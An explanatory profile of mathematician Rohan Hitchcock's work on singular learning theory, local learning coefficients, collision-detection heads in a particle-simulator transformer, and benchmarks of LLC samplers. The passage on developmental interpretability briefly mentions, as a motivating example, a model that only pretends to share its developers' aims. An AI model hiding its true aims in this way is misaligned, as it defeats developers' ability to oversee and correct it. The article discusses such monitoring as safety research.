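# Rohan Hitchcock: from mathematics at Melbourne to singular learning theory and AI alignment research

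## Who is Rohan Hitchcock, and what is singular learning theory?

Rohan Hitchcock is an Australian-trained mathematician who studies how the geometry of a neural network's errors relates to what the network learns. Hitchcock wrote a master's thesis in algebra, which the mathematician Daniel Murfet's website, The Rising Sea, lists under October 2022. Hitchcock then did doctoral research at the University of Melbourne and at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, with Jonathan Manton as supervisor, according to the university's *Rohan Hitchcock* page. *Emergence of Computational Structure in a Neural Network Physics Simulator* (Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues, April 2025) examines a network trained to imitate colliding particles. A second paper, from July 2025, is about algorithms that sample a network's parameters. By 2026 Hitchcock was affiliated with Resolution, a nonprofit that works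 on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue the aims people intend for them.

Both papers rely on singular learning theory (SLT), a mathematical theory of learning from data that Sumio Watanabe developed in Japan with students and collaborators over about twenty years. Most of classical statistics assumes that a model has one best setting and that the model's error rises steadily in every direction away from that setting. SLT drops that assumption, which neural networks violate.

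### The loss landscape and its degenerate minima

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. The loss L(w) is the network's average error when its parameters are set to the values w. For Hitchcock's simulator, the error is the squared difference between the particles' true and predicted next states. With only two parameters, the loss forms a surface above a plane, high where the network does badly and low where it does well. Real networks have millions or billions of parameters, but researchers still picture the loss this way and call it a loss landscape. Training is a search for low points in this landscape. The usual method, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), repeatedly estimates the slope from a small batch of data and takes a step downhill.

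Watanabe calls a model regular if different parameters always give different predictions and every small change in the parameters changes the predictions at a nonzero rate (technically, the Fisher information matrix is positive definite). Around the best parameter of a regular model, the loss curves upward in every direction, and its second derivatives describe its shape completely for practical purposes. A model that fails either condition is singular.

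A simple example shows why the minima of a neural network's loss are not isolated. Many networks use a unit called a ReLU, which passes positive inputs on unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Doubling the weights leading into such a unit and halving the weights leading out doesn't change what the network computes. Each minimum therefore lies on a curve of equally good ones. In *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, an episode of the podcast AXRP, Murfet told Filan that such symmetries are the boring part, since they occur everywhere in the landscape. The interesting part is how degeneracy differs from one solution to another.

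A toy network with two parameters shows such a difference. It multiplies its input by a and then by b, and the correct output is always zero. Up to a constant, the loss is a²b², which is zero whenever a = 0 or b = 0, so the minima form a cross. From a point on one arm, the loss stays at zero only along that arm. From the centre, it stays at zero along either arm but rises on a diagonal, although all the second derivatives at the centre are zero. Mathematicians call a minimum degenerate when the loss has no curvature in some directions, as here. Hitchcock and colleagues state that the minima of all non-trivial neural networks are degenerate and not isolated, and their work builds on this fact.

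### The local learning coefficient

Second derivatives cannot measure how degenerate a minimum is, because some of them are zero at a degenerate minimum. Watanabe measured volume instead. His definition covers the whole parameter space, and Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) adapted it to the neighbourhood of a single minimum in *The Local Learning Coefficient*.

Take a minimum w* and allow a small extra loss ε. Let V(ε) be the volume of the nearby parameters whose loss exceeds the minimum by less than ε. As ε shrinks to zero, so does this volume, and it does so according to a fixed law:

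V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient (LLC), which is always a rational number. The whole number m, the multiplicity, is often 1, in which case the logarithm drops out and V(ε) is proportional to ε^λ. A low LLC means the volume shrinks slowly as ε decreases, so many parameters near the minimum are almost as good as the minimum itself.

As a one-parameter example of the definition, suppose the loss is w². It is at most ε when w lies between −ε^(1/2) and ε^(1/2), an interval of length 2ε^(1/2), so λ = 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, the interval runs from −ε^(1/4) to ε^(1/4) and has length 2ε^(1/4), so λ = 1/4. At ε = 0.0001 the two lengths are 0.02 and 0.2, so the second interval is 10 times as long as the first. At ε = 0.00000001 they are 0.0002 and 0.02, and the second is 100 times as long. Both functions have a single minimum at zero, but the minimum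 of w⁴ is degenerate because its second derivative is zero there. The lower LLC of w⁴ reflects this degeneracy, even though no flat line of minima runs through the point.

At a regular minimum, the LLC depends only on the number of parameters. If the loss is shaped like a bowl in d dimensions, the parameters whose loss is within ε of the minimum form an ellipsoid with d axes. Each axis has a length proportional to ε^(1/2), so the volume is proportional to ε^(d/2) and λ = d/2, half the number of parameters. Making the bowl steeper changes the constant c but not the exponent. In the example Murfet gave Filan, a model has ten parameters but its loss near the minimum is a sum of only eight squares, so two directions are free and λ is 4 instead of 5. In simple cases, then, the LLC is half the number of parameters that affect the loss, though the w⁴ example shows that a parameter can also count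 as half a parameter.

The logarithm appears in the area formula at the centre of the cross. In the square where a and b both run from −1 to 1, the region with a²b² below ε has area 4ε^(1/2)(1 + ½ log 1/ε), so λ = 1/2 and m = 2. At ε = 0.0001 the area is about 0.22, compared with about 0.0003 for the ordinary bowl a² + b², which has λ = 1.

Lau and colleagues also interpret the LLC in terms of information. Halving the permitted error requires specifying the parameters more precisely, which takes λ more bits. They therefore treat the LLC as a measure of complexity, and degenerate minima as simple. Researchers can seldom calculate the LLC exactly for networks of realistic size, so they estimate it by sampling parameters around the point of interest.

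### Why the posterior favours low coefficients

SLT describes Bayesian learning, in which the learner keeps a probability distribution over all parameters instead of settling on one. The learner starts with a distribution called the prior and reweights it by how well each parameter accounts for the data, which gives the posterior. After n data points, the posterior density at w is proportional to the prior density at w times exp(−nL(w)), where L(w) is the average loss on those data points and the loss on each point is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives it.

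An extra loss of ε therefore multiplies the density by exp(−nε). The density barely changes where the extra loss is well below 1/n, and falls almost to zero where it is well above 1/n. The probability around a minimum is thus roughly proportional to V(1/n), the volume of parameters whose loss is within 1/n of the minimum, and that volume shrinks like n^(−λ). Of two minima with equal loss, the one with the lower LLC has more probability around it. With 10,000 data points, 1/n is 0.0001, so the intervals calculated above show that a well shaped like w⁴ holds about ten times the probability of a well shaped like w², given the same prior, and this ratio grows with more data.

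When the losses differ, the learner faces a trade-off, which SLT expresses through the free energy of a region, the negative logarithm of the posterior weight in it before normalisation. To leading order it is

F ≈ nL(w*) + λ log n

and the region with the lowest F holds the most probability. The first term grows much faster than the second. Suppose region A has a loss 0.001 higher than region B, but an LLC lower by 1. A holds the advantage as long as 0.001n is less than log n, which is the case up to about 9,100 data points. Beyond that the probability moves over to B, the more accurate and more complex solution. SLT calls such a shift a phase transition, by analogy with physics. Nothing like it happens in a regular model, where the posterior just narrows around the best parameter as data accumulate.

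In *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, Hoogland (2025) uses the formula to address the old question of why networks with a billion parameters generalise well in practice. Classical theory implies that they should generalise badly, because expected error on new data grows with the number of parameters. Their good performance is less surprising if the penalty depends on degeneracy rather than the raw parameter count. Murfet pointed out to Filan that the formula holds as n goes to infinity, and that at any actual n the smaller terms it leaves out could in principle hide the transitions. Experiments are needed to determine whether the transitions occur in a given network.

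### Developmental interpretability and the case for safety

Interpretability research tries to work out what a neural network computes internally. Mechanistic interpretability looks in a trained network for features, which are internal representations of some property of the input, and circuits, which are groups of components that together perform a recognisable task. In *Towards Developmental Interpretability*, Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues (2023) proposed studying this structure as it forms during training. They took the name from developmental biology, which explains an organism by following its growth from the embryo.

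They took as a working hypothesis that enough of a network's structure forms in phase transitions to organise the whole study around them. A new structure should alter the geometry around the network's current parameters, and this should show up as a change in the LLC, even where the loss curve looks smooth. Researchers could save copies of the network throughout training, estimate the LLC of each, and inspect the network closely around the times when the trend in the estimates changes.

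This approach appeals to AI safety researchers because behaviour alone can mislead. Two models may act identically on every training example but differently in use. Hoogland's example is a model that only pretends to share its developers' aims. Hoogland and colleagues hoped to tell evaluators when a structural change happens and which parameters it involves. In the best case, developers could intervene before a dangerous capability forms, or stop the training run. A LessWrong commenter, johnswentworth, thought they had undersold the idea, because a network changes slowly enough between transitions for an observer to extrapolate, so safety monitoring would otherwise fail exactly at the transitions.

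A later post, *SLT for AI Safety*, proposes using the theory to shape networks as well as interpret them. Patterns in the training data shape the loss landscape, which shapes the course of training, which determines the algorithms in the finished network. If researchers could work backwards through these steps, even in part, they could choose data that produces the algorithms they want. The post presents this as a hypothesis, with the caveat that success would not guarantee safety by itself.

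The experimental support is modest. Hoogland et al., in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, tracked the LLC in two transformers, the type of network behind current language models. One learned language and the other learned to solve linear regression problems from examples in its input. In both, changes in the LLC divided training into distinct periods, and these changes coincided with changes in internal structure and behaviour. They call this "suggestive evidence" of a link, which seems right, since the evidence is a coincidence in time in two networks of about three million and fifty thousand parameters. *Timaeus's First Four Months*, a February 2024 progress report from the nonprofit behind much of this work, adds that the transitions were not necessarily fast when counted in training steps, so Timaeus began to call them "developmental stages" instead.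 This somewhat weakens johnswentworth's argument, which depends on the changes being sudden.

Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment theorist, reviewed the 2023 proposal on LessWrong around the end of 2024. Kosoy ranked the programme among the most interesting in alignment but identified a gap in its foundation. SLT's theorems concern ideal Bayesian inference, which no computer can carry out at scale, whereas engineers train networks by SGD. The theorems describe a posterior that spreads over the whole loss landscape and shifts as data accumulate, and they don't guarantee that an SGD run, which is a single point moving downhill, passes through the same phases. Kosoy suggested that an extension of SLT might replace ideal inference with a workable algorithm, perhaps a sampling method whose speed of convergence depends on some geometric property of the loss.

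None of the proposal's four authors had replied under the review by September 2025, but they had always been open about the gap. The proposal lists the relation between the two kinds of transition as an open question, and expects one to exist because the same loss landscape governs both processes. Murfet had told Filan that the step from Bayesian learning to SGD lacks a rigorous justification. The closest later answer is in Hoogland's talk of September 2025, which treats Bayesian learning as a model of SGD. Researchers derive predictions in the idealised setting and then check them on networks trained with SGD. This is a reasonable way to do science, but it doesn't answer Kosoy's theoretical objection, and a match in one network gives limited assurance about others.

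Degeneracy also affects gradient descent directly, apart from its role in Bayesian inference. In an idealised descent with infinitely small steps, a parameter approaches the minimum of w² exponentially fast but the minimum of w⁴ only as a power of time, as Hitchcock and colleagues show in an appendix. The exponent that governs this speed is a different quantity from the LLC, and they note that the general relation between the two is not fully understood.

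## How did Hitchcock move from algebra to neural networks at Melbourne?

Hitchcock's October 2022 master's thesis is titled *Differentiation, Division and the Bicategory of Landau-Ginzburg Models*. Landau-Ginzburg models come from physics, but in this branch of algebra each one is a polynomial with well-behaved critical points (the points where all its first derivatives are zero). Mathematicians study these polynomials using matrix factorisations.

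A matrix factorisation is a kind of square root of a polynomial. For example, if D is the 2 by 2 matrix with rows (0, x²) and (x³, 0), then D² is x⁵ times the identity matrix, so D is a matrix factorisation of x⁵. *The cut operation on matrix factorisations* (Murfet, 2014) defines the general case in the same way, with blocks of polynomials in place of x² and x³. For x⁵ the matrix adds little to the ordinary product x²·x³, but matrices can also factorise some polynomials that have no ordinary factors. The polynomial x² + y² has no factors over the real numbers, but the block with rows (x, y) and (−y, x) times the block with rows (x, −y) and (y, x) is x² + y² times the identity.

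Differentiating the equation D² = x⁵ gives DD′ + D′D = 5x⁴, where D′ is the matrix of derivatives. Algebraists usually compare maps between factorisations only up to homotopy, ignoring any difference of the form Dh + hD, so multiplying by 5x⁴ counts as multiplying by zero. The effect of multiplying by a polynomial then depends only on its remainder on division by x⁴, which is a combination of 1, x, x² and x³. Hitchcock's title suggests a thesis about operations of this sort.

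The objects of the bicategory are all the polynomials. An arrow from W(x) to V(y) is a matrix factorisation of V(y) − W(x), and a second layer of arrows consists of the maps between factorisations. Carqueville and Murfet (2012) give the physical picture in *Adjunctions and defects in Landau-Ginzburg models*. A surface is divided into regions, each with its own theory, given by one of the polynomials. The line between two regions is a matrix factorisation, and the maps sit at points on the lines. Composing two arrows corresponds to pushing two neighbouring lines together into one.

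Composition is hard to compute. Combining an arrow from W(x) to V(y) with one from V(y) to U(z) should give a result in x and z alone, but the matrices still contain y. Treating 1, y, y² and so on as separate coordinates gives a matrix with infinitely many rows, which Murfet calls "a nuisance". Murfet makes the matrix finite by keeping only remainders modulo the derivatives of V. If V is y⁵, for example, only 1, y, y² and y³ remain. Up to homotopy, this finite matrix amounts to several copies of the true composite, and an extra set of operators that form a Clifford algebra is used to keep track of the copies.

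### From singularities to simulators

Both this algebra and singular learning theory involve singularities. The critical point of x⁵ is degenerate in the same sense as the minimum of w⁴, because the second derivative is zero there. But when the coefficients are ordinary numbers, Carqueville and Murfet require the critical points of a Landau-Ginzburg model to be isolated, and neural networks don't meet this condition. It excludes even a²b², the loss of the two-parameter toy network, whose critical points form a cross.

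Other students around Murfet were already applying geometry to neural networks. The Rising Sea lists master's theses by Liam Carroll (*Phase transitions in neural networks*, October 2021), Spencer Wong (*From Analytic to Algebraic: The Algebraic Geometry of Two Layer Neural Networks*, May 2022) and Matthew Farrugia-Roberts (*Structural Degeneracy in Neural Networks*, October 2022, the same month as Hitchcock's). Murfet supervised Carroll's thesis, which worked through parts of Watanabe's theory for small networks, according to Carroll's web page *Singular Learning Theory (SLT)*. Some of these students went on to alignment research. Carroll later had joint funding from Timaeus and the Gradient Institute, according to the Alignment Forum profile *Liam Carroll*. Farrugia-Roberts worked at Timaeus before starting a doctorate at Oxford in 2024, according to the Oxford profile *Matthew Farrugia-Roberts*.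 Hitchcock may well have met singular learning theory among these students, but this is inferred from the theses' titles and dates.

Hitchcock's doctorate was in electrical engineering. The University of Melbourne lists its title as *Beyond the Black Box: Developing physically informed ML architectures for accelerating particle based models*, but gives no start or completion date. A CSIRO AI for Missions scholarship funded it. CSIRO's *AI for Missions PhD Program* describes 16 of these scholarships, each worth $40,500 a year or a $10,000 top-up to other support, as part of a $25 million investment over four years.

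One project in CSIRO's *Program list* closely matches the thesis title. Manton and Richard Scalzo of CSIRO supervised the project, which was about using neural networks to speed up physical simulations. According to the description, most early work treated the network as a black box and left known physical laws and symmetries out of its design, which made networks large, slow to train and less accurate than they could be. Because nobody yet knows how such networks work, the project proposed to change the training process first. CSIRO does not name the student, so the match with Hitchcock is only probable.

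The April 2025 paper, *Emergence of Computational Structure in a Neural Network Physics Simulator*, came out of this doctorate but examines the more basic question of how a network that imitates physics develops parts with recognisable functions. Hitchcock wrote it with Manton, Scalzo, Gary Delaney of CSIRO and Jingge Zhu of the university. All five formulated the question, while Hitchcock ran the experiments, analysed the results and wrote the first draft. Hitchcock and colleagues presented it at XAI4Science, a workshop at the 2025 ICLR machine learning conference.

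### The particle system and the network

Each simulation has 64 identical discs in a two-dimensional box, 28 disc diameters wide and 14 high. The discs start at random positions with random velocities, fall under gravity, collide and settle. When two discs overlap, a damped spring force pushes them apart. A conventional simulator computes 1,024 short time steps, by which point the discs have generally stopped moving. The network learns to predict each state from the one before. Hitchcock and colleagues trained it from scratch five times, never showing it the same example twice. Each run had 64,000 steps of 64 examples, or about 4.1 million examples in total.

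The network is a modified transformer. In a language model, components called attention heads move information between words. Each head gives every available word a score and collects information from each in proportion to its score. In Hitchcock's network, particles take the place of words. The network has four layers, called blocks, with eight heads in each. A particle cannot attend to itself, and a head can leave some of its attention unassigned, which makes sense for a particle touching nothing.

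The network outputs an acceleration for each particle, and a fixed formula adds gravity and calculates the new velocity and position, so the network has to learn only the effect of collisions with other particles and the walls. When the researchers fed the trained networks their own output for 1,000 steps, the motion looked right and the total energy fell much as it does in the conventional simulator. They did not compare running times, so the paper does not show whether the network would serve the doctorate's practical aim of faster simulation.

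### Heads that detect collisions

Hitchcock and colleagues looked for heads that respond to collisions by measuring the share of each head's attention that went to particles within a small fixed distance. This share is the head's collision detection score. By the end of training, many heads scored near 0.95 and many others near zero, with smaller clusters between about 0.3 and 0.8. The researchers call the high-scoring heads true collision detection heads and those in the middle partial ones. One partial head, which scored 0.78, seemed to detect collisions only once the particles had nearly settled. Both kinds appeared in all five runs, in every block except the first.

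Pictures of the attention patterns agree with the scores, but every true head also behaves anomalously in places, often for particles near the top of the pile. The researchers have no good explanation for this. They also did not disable any of the heads to see whether the simulation got worse, so while the heads clearly respond to collisions, the evidence that the network relies on them to calculate the collision forces is indirect.

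The researchers also tracked, for each head, the correlation between the attention one particle gives another and the distance between them, averaged over all pairs. In collision heads the size of this correlation, |c|, eventually shrinks during training, probably because a head that responds only to contact ignores differences among longer distances. The shrinkage appeared to follow a power law, |c| = A·t^(−α), where t is the number of training steps. This power law is a straight line with slope −α when both axes are logarithmic.

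One head in the first of the five runs went through two such stages. From about step 4,400 to step 12,000, |c| fell from roughly 0.30 to 0.22 with an exponent of 0.32, and the head detected collisions only near the bottom of the box. From about step 15,000 to the end, the exponent was 0.08 and the head detected collisions almost everywhere. The researchers report a change from partial to true detection only in this head.

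They fitted power laws to 44 heads in all. Six other collision heads did not fit the pattern, because the correlation grew instead of shrinking in three and the other three followed no clear power law. No head without collision detection followed a power law, so the pattern is a good marker of collision detection in this network.

The evidence that the curves are power laws is weaker. The researchers chose the straight sections by eye and did not test other kinds of curve. Each section covers less than a fivefold increase in training steps, and over so short a range many smooth curves look straight on a logarithmic plot. In the second stage of the two-stage head, |c| fell by only about 11 per cent in 49,000 steps. The fits explain between 53 and 98 per cent of the variation in log |c|.

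### Measuring degeneracy one head at a time

The researchers compared these curves with the local learning coefficient (LLC). They held the rest of the network fixed and estimated the LLC for the parameters of a single head, a method that Wang and colleagues had used on language models in 2024. A sampling algorithm starts from a saved copy of the network and wanders through nearby settings by noisy gradient steps, with a pull back towards the start. The estimate is

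λ̂ = nβ × (average loss while wandering − loss at the start)

where Hitchcock and colleagues set the factor nβ to 1,385. An average rise in loss of 0.0072, for example, gives an estimate of 10. The more degenerate the starting point, the less the loss rises and the lower the estimate.

The plotted LLC estimates lie between 0 and about 12. A head of this size has thousands of parameters, and the LLC at a regular minimum is half the parameter count, so it would be in the thousands. By this measure the heads are extremely degenerate. In most cases the estimate levelled off while the correlation followed a power law. In the two-stage head it levelled off briefly during the first stage, then climbed to a higher plateau in the second. The head was a better detector in the second stage, when its LLC was higher, which fits the trade-off between accuracy and complexity in Watanabe's theory.

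One weakness of these estimates is that the LLC describes the shape of a minimum, and a network in the middle of training may not be at one. Another is that the sampler was hard to tune. Settings that suited late copies of the network were too slow for early ones, and a larger step size made the sampler diverge on the late ones. No single choice worked for every head throughout training, so the researchers show LLC curves for only 21 heads. Hitchcock examined samplers of this kind in the July 2025 paper, also written during the doctorate.

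The power law became clear well before the LLC levelled off, and the correlation between attention and distance located the change between the two stages more sharply than the LLC did. Hitchcock and colleagues suggest that tracking the behaviour of components may reveal new structure earlier than the LLC does. That would be useful for monitoring, but a researcher has to suspect that a head detects collisions before choosing to correlate its attention with distance, whereas measuring the LLC requires no such guess.

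### The "effective potential"

In physics, a potential is a function whose slope determines how something moves, as the shape of a valley determines how a ball rolls. Hitchcock and colleagues propose that a collision head develops as if it were moving in its own "effective potential", which has a degenerate critical point. On this account, the two-stage head moved from one effective potential to another when it changed its behaviour.

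The mathematics comes from Stanisław Łojasiewicz, who proved that near a minimum with value f\*, the steepness of a smooth enough (analytic) function f is at least a constant times (f − f\*)^θ, for some θ between 1/2 and 1. If θ can be 1/2, a point sliding downhill approaches the set of minima exponentially fast. If the smallest possible θ is larger, the guaranteed rate is only a power law, with the distance shrinking at least as fast as t^(−α), where

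α = (1 − θ)/(2θ − 1)

For w⁴, θ is 3/4 and α is 1/2, so halving the distance takes about four times as long.

In the toy network, this slow, power-law descent occurs at the centre of the cross, where the arms meet and the set of minima is itself singular. Elsewhere on the arms, descent is exponential despite the flat direction, because the loss curves upward on either side. This weakens one of the paper's arguments. The researchers studied one design on one task, and they expect similar power laws elsewhere partly because all non-trivial networks have degenerate loss landscapes. But a network can have plenty of degeneracy of the kind found along the arms and still converge exponentially.

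The experiment also does not fully match the theorem. The theorem describes exact, continuous descent, but Hitchcock trained the network with Adam, which takes noisy steps and rescales them for each parameter. The theorem limits how far a quantity is from its final value, while the fits use the correlation itself, as if its final value were zero. The effective potential is still a hypothesis, as the researchers present it.

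They also compare the emergence of a collision head to a second-order phase transition, such as a magnet losing its magnetism when heated. Power laws appear there too, because the magnet's free energy has a degenerate critical point at the transition temperature. The resemblance is suggestive, but the magnet's power law relates magnetisation to temperature, while the network's relates a correlation to training time. They also note that the standard calculation for the magnet assumes isolated critical points, which neural networks lack.

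If the power laws are real, training improves these structures ever more slowly, whereas under exponential convergence each halving of an error would take the same number of steps. With an exponent of 1, halving an error requires doubling the total amount of training. With an exponent of 0.32, it requires nearly nine times the total. Structures that form early would therefore be much better developed than those that form late, and developers who want to encourage or prevent a structure would do best to act early in training.

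Hitchcock and colleagues extend this to fine-tuning, the short extra training that developers use to adjust a finished model. They argue that fine-tuning is too brief to change a model's internal structures much. This would help explain other researchers' finding that unwanted behaviour can survive fine-tuning. But fine-tuning uses different data and so has a different loss landscape, and they did not test whether their argument holds for it.

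## What did Hitchcock and Jesse Hoogland find about sampling methods?

When researchers estimate the LLC of a realistic network by sampling, they have no true value to check the estimate against. In *From Global to Local: A Scalable Benchmark for Local Posterior Sampling* (July 2025, later revised), Hitchcock and Jesse Hoogland, one of the researchers behind developmental interpretability, tested five samplers on networks whose exact LLCs can be calculated. Samplers that set a separate step size for each parameter did best on large networks, but they overestimated the LLC in one set of smaller networks. No theory yet explains why any of the five should work.

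### How a random walk gives an estimate

The standard sampler is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). It starts at the parameter under study, w₀, and repeatedly changes the current parameter w by

Δw = −(ε/2) · [γ(w − w₀) + nβ·g] + √ε · η

Here g is the gradient, the slope of the loss for each parameter, estimated from a small batch of data. The last term adds random noise, with η drawn from a standard normal distribution. The step size ε controls how far the sampler moves each time, γ controls the pull back towards w₀, and nβ controls the pull towards lower loss. The noise keeps the sampler from settling at a low point. If the steps are small enough, the sampler spends time in each nearby region roughly in proportion to that region's posterior probability.

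Researchers discard the early steps, called the burn-in, and average the loss over the rest. As with the collision heads, they subtract the loss at w₀ from this average and multiply by nβ to get the estimate, where n is the number of data points and β is usually 1/log n. With n = 10,000, log n is about 9.21 and nβ is about 1,086. If the average loss is 0.005 higher than the loss at w₀, the estimate is about 5.4.

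The one-parameter examples show why this recovers the right exponent. Suppose the loss is w² and the pull back to w₀ is negligible. A perfect sampler would visit each w with frequency proportional to exp(−nβw²), so the average of w² would be 1/(2nβ). Multiplying by nβ gives 1/2, the LLC of w². For w⁴, the average loss would be 1/(4nβ), which gives 1/4.

SGLD samples imperfectly because its steps have a finite size. For a bowl-shaped loss, the estimate is too high by a factor of 1/(1 − εk/4), where ε is the step size and k is nβ times the second derivative. This is an error of 11 per cent when εk is 0.4, and the sampler diverges when εk reaches 4. Smaller steps reduce the error but take longer, since the loss needs roughly 1/(εk) steps to approach its final level. If one direction curves 10,000 times as sharply as another, a step size that gives εk = 0.4 in the sharp direction needs about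 25,000 steps in the shallow one. The estimate therefore tends to be too high when the step size is too large and too low when it is too small. Nobody has worked out the size of the error for degenerate landscapes, and *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) lists it as an open problem.

### Why the existing proofs don't apply

Mathematicians have proved that SGLD converges to the posterior if the step size gradually shrinks, but only under certain assumptions. One is that the gradient grows at most linearly with distance from some fixed point. Hitchcock and Hoogland proved that deep linear networks violate this assumption.

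A deep linear network multiplies its input by N matrices in turn, so its output is W_N···W₂W₁x. Each entry of the combined matrix is a sum of products of N parameters, one from each layer. Squaring the error doubles the degree, so the loss is a polynomial of degree 2N in the parameters. Hitchcock and Hoogland checked that the terms of highest degree do not cancel, except with probability zero. The gradient can therefore grow like the distance to the power 2N − 1, and the assumption holds only for N = 1, where there is no degeneracy.

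Fast-growing gradients can also make a sampler diverge in practice. Suppose the loss is w⁴, whose slope is 4w³, and each step subtracts 0.01 times the slope. Starting from w = 8, the next positions are about −12, 65 and −11,000. With a loss of w², the same rule would approach zero from any starting point. The toy network with loss a²b² behaves like w⁴ along the diagonal a = b, so a sampler that moves far enough from the minimum can fail to return.

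Hitchcock and Hoogland think such assumptions are unlikely to be compatible with degenerate landscapes in general. They argue that researchers should judge a sampler by how faithfully it represents the area around its starting point, rather than by whether it eventually covers the whole posterior. The LLC describes one neighbourhood, so a sampler can measure it without visiting the rest of the landscape. Standard test functions for optimisers are little help because they mostly test whether a method handles many separate minima and often ignore degeneracy.

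### Networks with known answers

Earlier researchers had tested SGLD in other ways. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) compared it with the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm (MALA), which adds a test that accepts or rejects each proposed step. On a small ReLU network with two hidden layers of twenty units, the two methods gave similar estimates, though this does not prove that either is right. SGLD was much faster, especially with large datasets.

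Lau and colleagues compared SGLD's estimates with exact values for deep linear networks, but they tuned its settings only once for each batch of experiments. When they calculated how often MALA would have accepted SGLD's steps, the rate varied widely between networks, which suggested that some estimates might be poor. Hitchcock and Hoogland generated their networks in the same way but compared several samplers over a range of step sizes.

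Deep linear networks are useful for this purpose because they are degenerate and mathematically tractable. They can compute only linear functions, but many combinations of matrices have the same product. In 2024 Miki Aoyagi published a formula for their learning coefficient that depends only on the width of each layer and the rank of the product (the number of independent directions in its output). For a network with two 2-by-2 matrices, and so eight parameters, the formula gives 3/2 if the correct product is zero and 2 if it is invertible. A regular model with eight parameters would have an LLC of 4.

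Aoyagi's formula gives the lowest LLC among the optimal parameters, and some of them can have a higher LLC. In the example with a zero product, the network computes the same function whether both matrices are zero or only W₁ is zero and W₂ is invertible. The LLC is 3/2 in the first case. It is 2 in the second, because the loss curves upward in the four directions that change W₁ and is constant in the other four.

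Hitchcock and Hoogland did not draw this distinction in the first version of the paper. They filled each matrix with random numbers and then, with probability one half, lowered its rank by setting some rows or columns to zero. They took Aoyagi's value as the true LLC at the resulting parameter. The small example shows that this value can be too low, and an estimate that matched it would then be an underestimate.

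In the revised version, they test "special" and "generic" optimal parameters separately. In geometry, a generic point is a typical member of a set and a special point is an exceptional one, like the centre of the cross formed by the minima of a²b². The networks with special points have about 100,000 to 100 million parameters, while those with generic points have up to about 10,000.

For the first version, Hitchcock and Hoogland generated 100 networks in each of four size classes. The largest class had between 2 and 40 layers, each with 500 to 3,000 units. Every sampler started at a known optimal parameter and took 50,000 steps, of which the first 45,000 were burn-in. With n set to one million, nβ was about 72,000. The experiments took about 1,000 hours of computing on H100 GPUs.

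### The five samplers

Plain SGLD uses one step size for all parameters. RMSPropSGLD, which Li and colleagues introduced in 2016, keeps a running average vᵢ of the squared gradient for each parameter i and gives that parameter its own step size:

εᵢ = ε / (√vᵢ + a)

where a is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If one parameter's gradients are typically 100 times as large as another's, its step size is about 100 times smaller, and the noise shrinks by a factor of 10 to match. This eases the conflict between sharp and shallow directions, as long as those directions line up with individual parameters.

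AdamSGLD adjusts step sizes similarly and replaces the current gradient with an average of recent ones. The other two samplers give the moving point a velocity, so it tends to keep moving in the same direction. In stochastic gradient Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (SGHMC), constant friction slows the point. In the stochastic gradient Nosé-Hoover thermostat (SGNHT), the friction rises when the point moves too fast and falls when it moves too slowly.

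### Results on linear networks

In the large networks, every sampler gave estimates that were right on average at some step size, but RMSPropSGLD and AdamSGLD did so over a wider range of step sizes. At the step sizes where plain SGLD's average error was close to zero, a significant fraction of its runs diverged. The wider range matters more than accuracy at the best step size, because a researcher who doesn't know the true LLC cannot tell which step size is accurate.

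The two adaptive samplers also had a small average error and varied less from network to network. Their advantage was clear in the classes from 1 million to 100 million parameters and less clear at 100,000. Hitchcock and Hoogland suggest that the best sampler may depend on the size of the problem.

Researchers often need to know only whether the LLC rises or falls, so Hitchcock and Hoogland also measured how often a sampler puts pairs of networks in the right order. If three networks have true LLCs of 10, 20 and 30 and the estimates are 5, 12 and 11, two of the three pairs are in the right order, even though every estimate is far too low. RMSPropSGLD and AdamSGLD again did better over a wider range of step sizes, and they began to order the networks well at step sizes too small to give accurate values. This is encouraging for developmental interpretability, but the test compared different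 networks, each at an exact minimum, rather than successive stages of one network.

The two adaptive samplers differed mainly in how they failed. Above a certain step size, RMSPropSGLD produced large spikes in the loss and estimates orders of magnitude above d/2, the highest value theoretically possible for a network with d parameters. AdamSGLD got worse gradually, and its loss curves showed no obvious sign of the problem. Hitchcock and Hoogland count the sudden failure as an advantage, because a researcher can see that the step size is too large even when the true LLC is unknown. RMSPropSGLD shows no such sign when the step size is too small.

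This ranking did not hold at the generic points in the revised version, where the adaptive samplers overestimated the LLC and plain SGLD was accurate. This may be because the adaptive samplers use a separate step size for each parameter. That works well when a whole row of a matrix is zero, because some individual parameters may then have no effect on the loss. But at a typical point, changing any one parameter usually means moving in a mixture of sharp and flat directions.

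Network size may also matter, because the networks with generic points were at least ten times smaller than those with special points, and the adaptive samplers' advantage had already weakened in the smallest class of the first version. It is also unclear whether trained networks are more like the generic points or the special ones, so these results don't settle which sampler to use on them.

### A test on a language model

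Hitchcock and Hoogland also compared plain SGLD with RMSPropSGLD on a small language model. The model was a four-layer transformer with eight attention heads per layer, trained for 75,000 steps on text from the Pile, a large public collection. They estimated the LLC of individual heads at several points in training, using four step sizes between 0.0001 and 0.003.

Hitchcock and Hoogland show results for the second head in the third layer. For that head, RMSPropSGLD gave similar LLC curves over a wider range of step sizes than plain SGLD, and its loss had fewer spikes. When the step size was too large, RMSPropSGLD returned no value. They warn that plain SGLD might instead return a plausible but wrong one.

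Nobody knows the true LLC of an attention head, so this test shows that RMSPropSGLD is more consistent but not that it is more accurate. The overestimates at generic points show that a sampler can be consistently wrong. Hitchcock and Hoogland still conclude in the revised version that the advantages of RMSPropSGLD carry over to other kinds of network. The evidence supports this for stability but is weak for accuracy.

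### What remains unexplained

Hitchcock and Hoogland acknowledge that deep linear networks may not contain every form of degeneracy found in other models. For example, a ReLU that never activates leaves its outgoing weights free to take any value, and a linear network has no such units. They call for a wider set of benchmarks.

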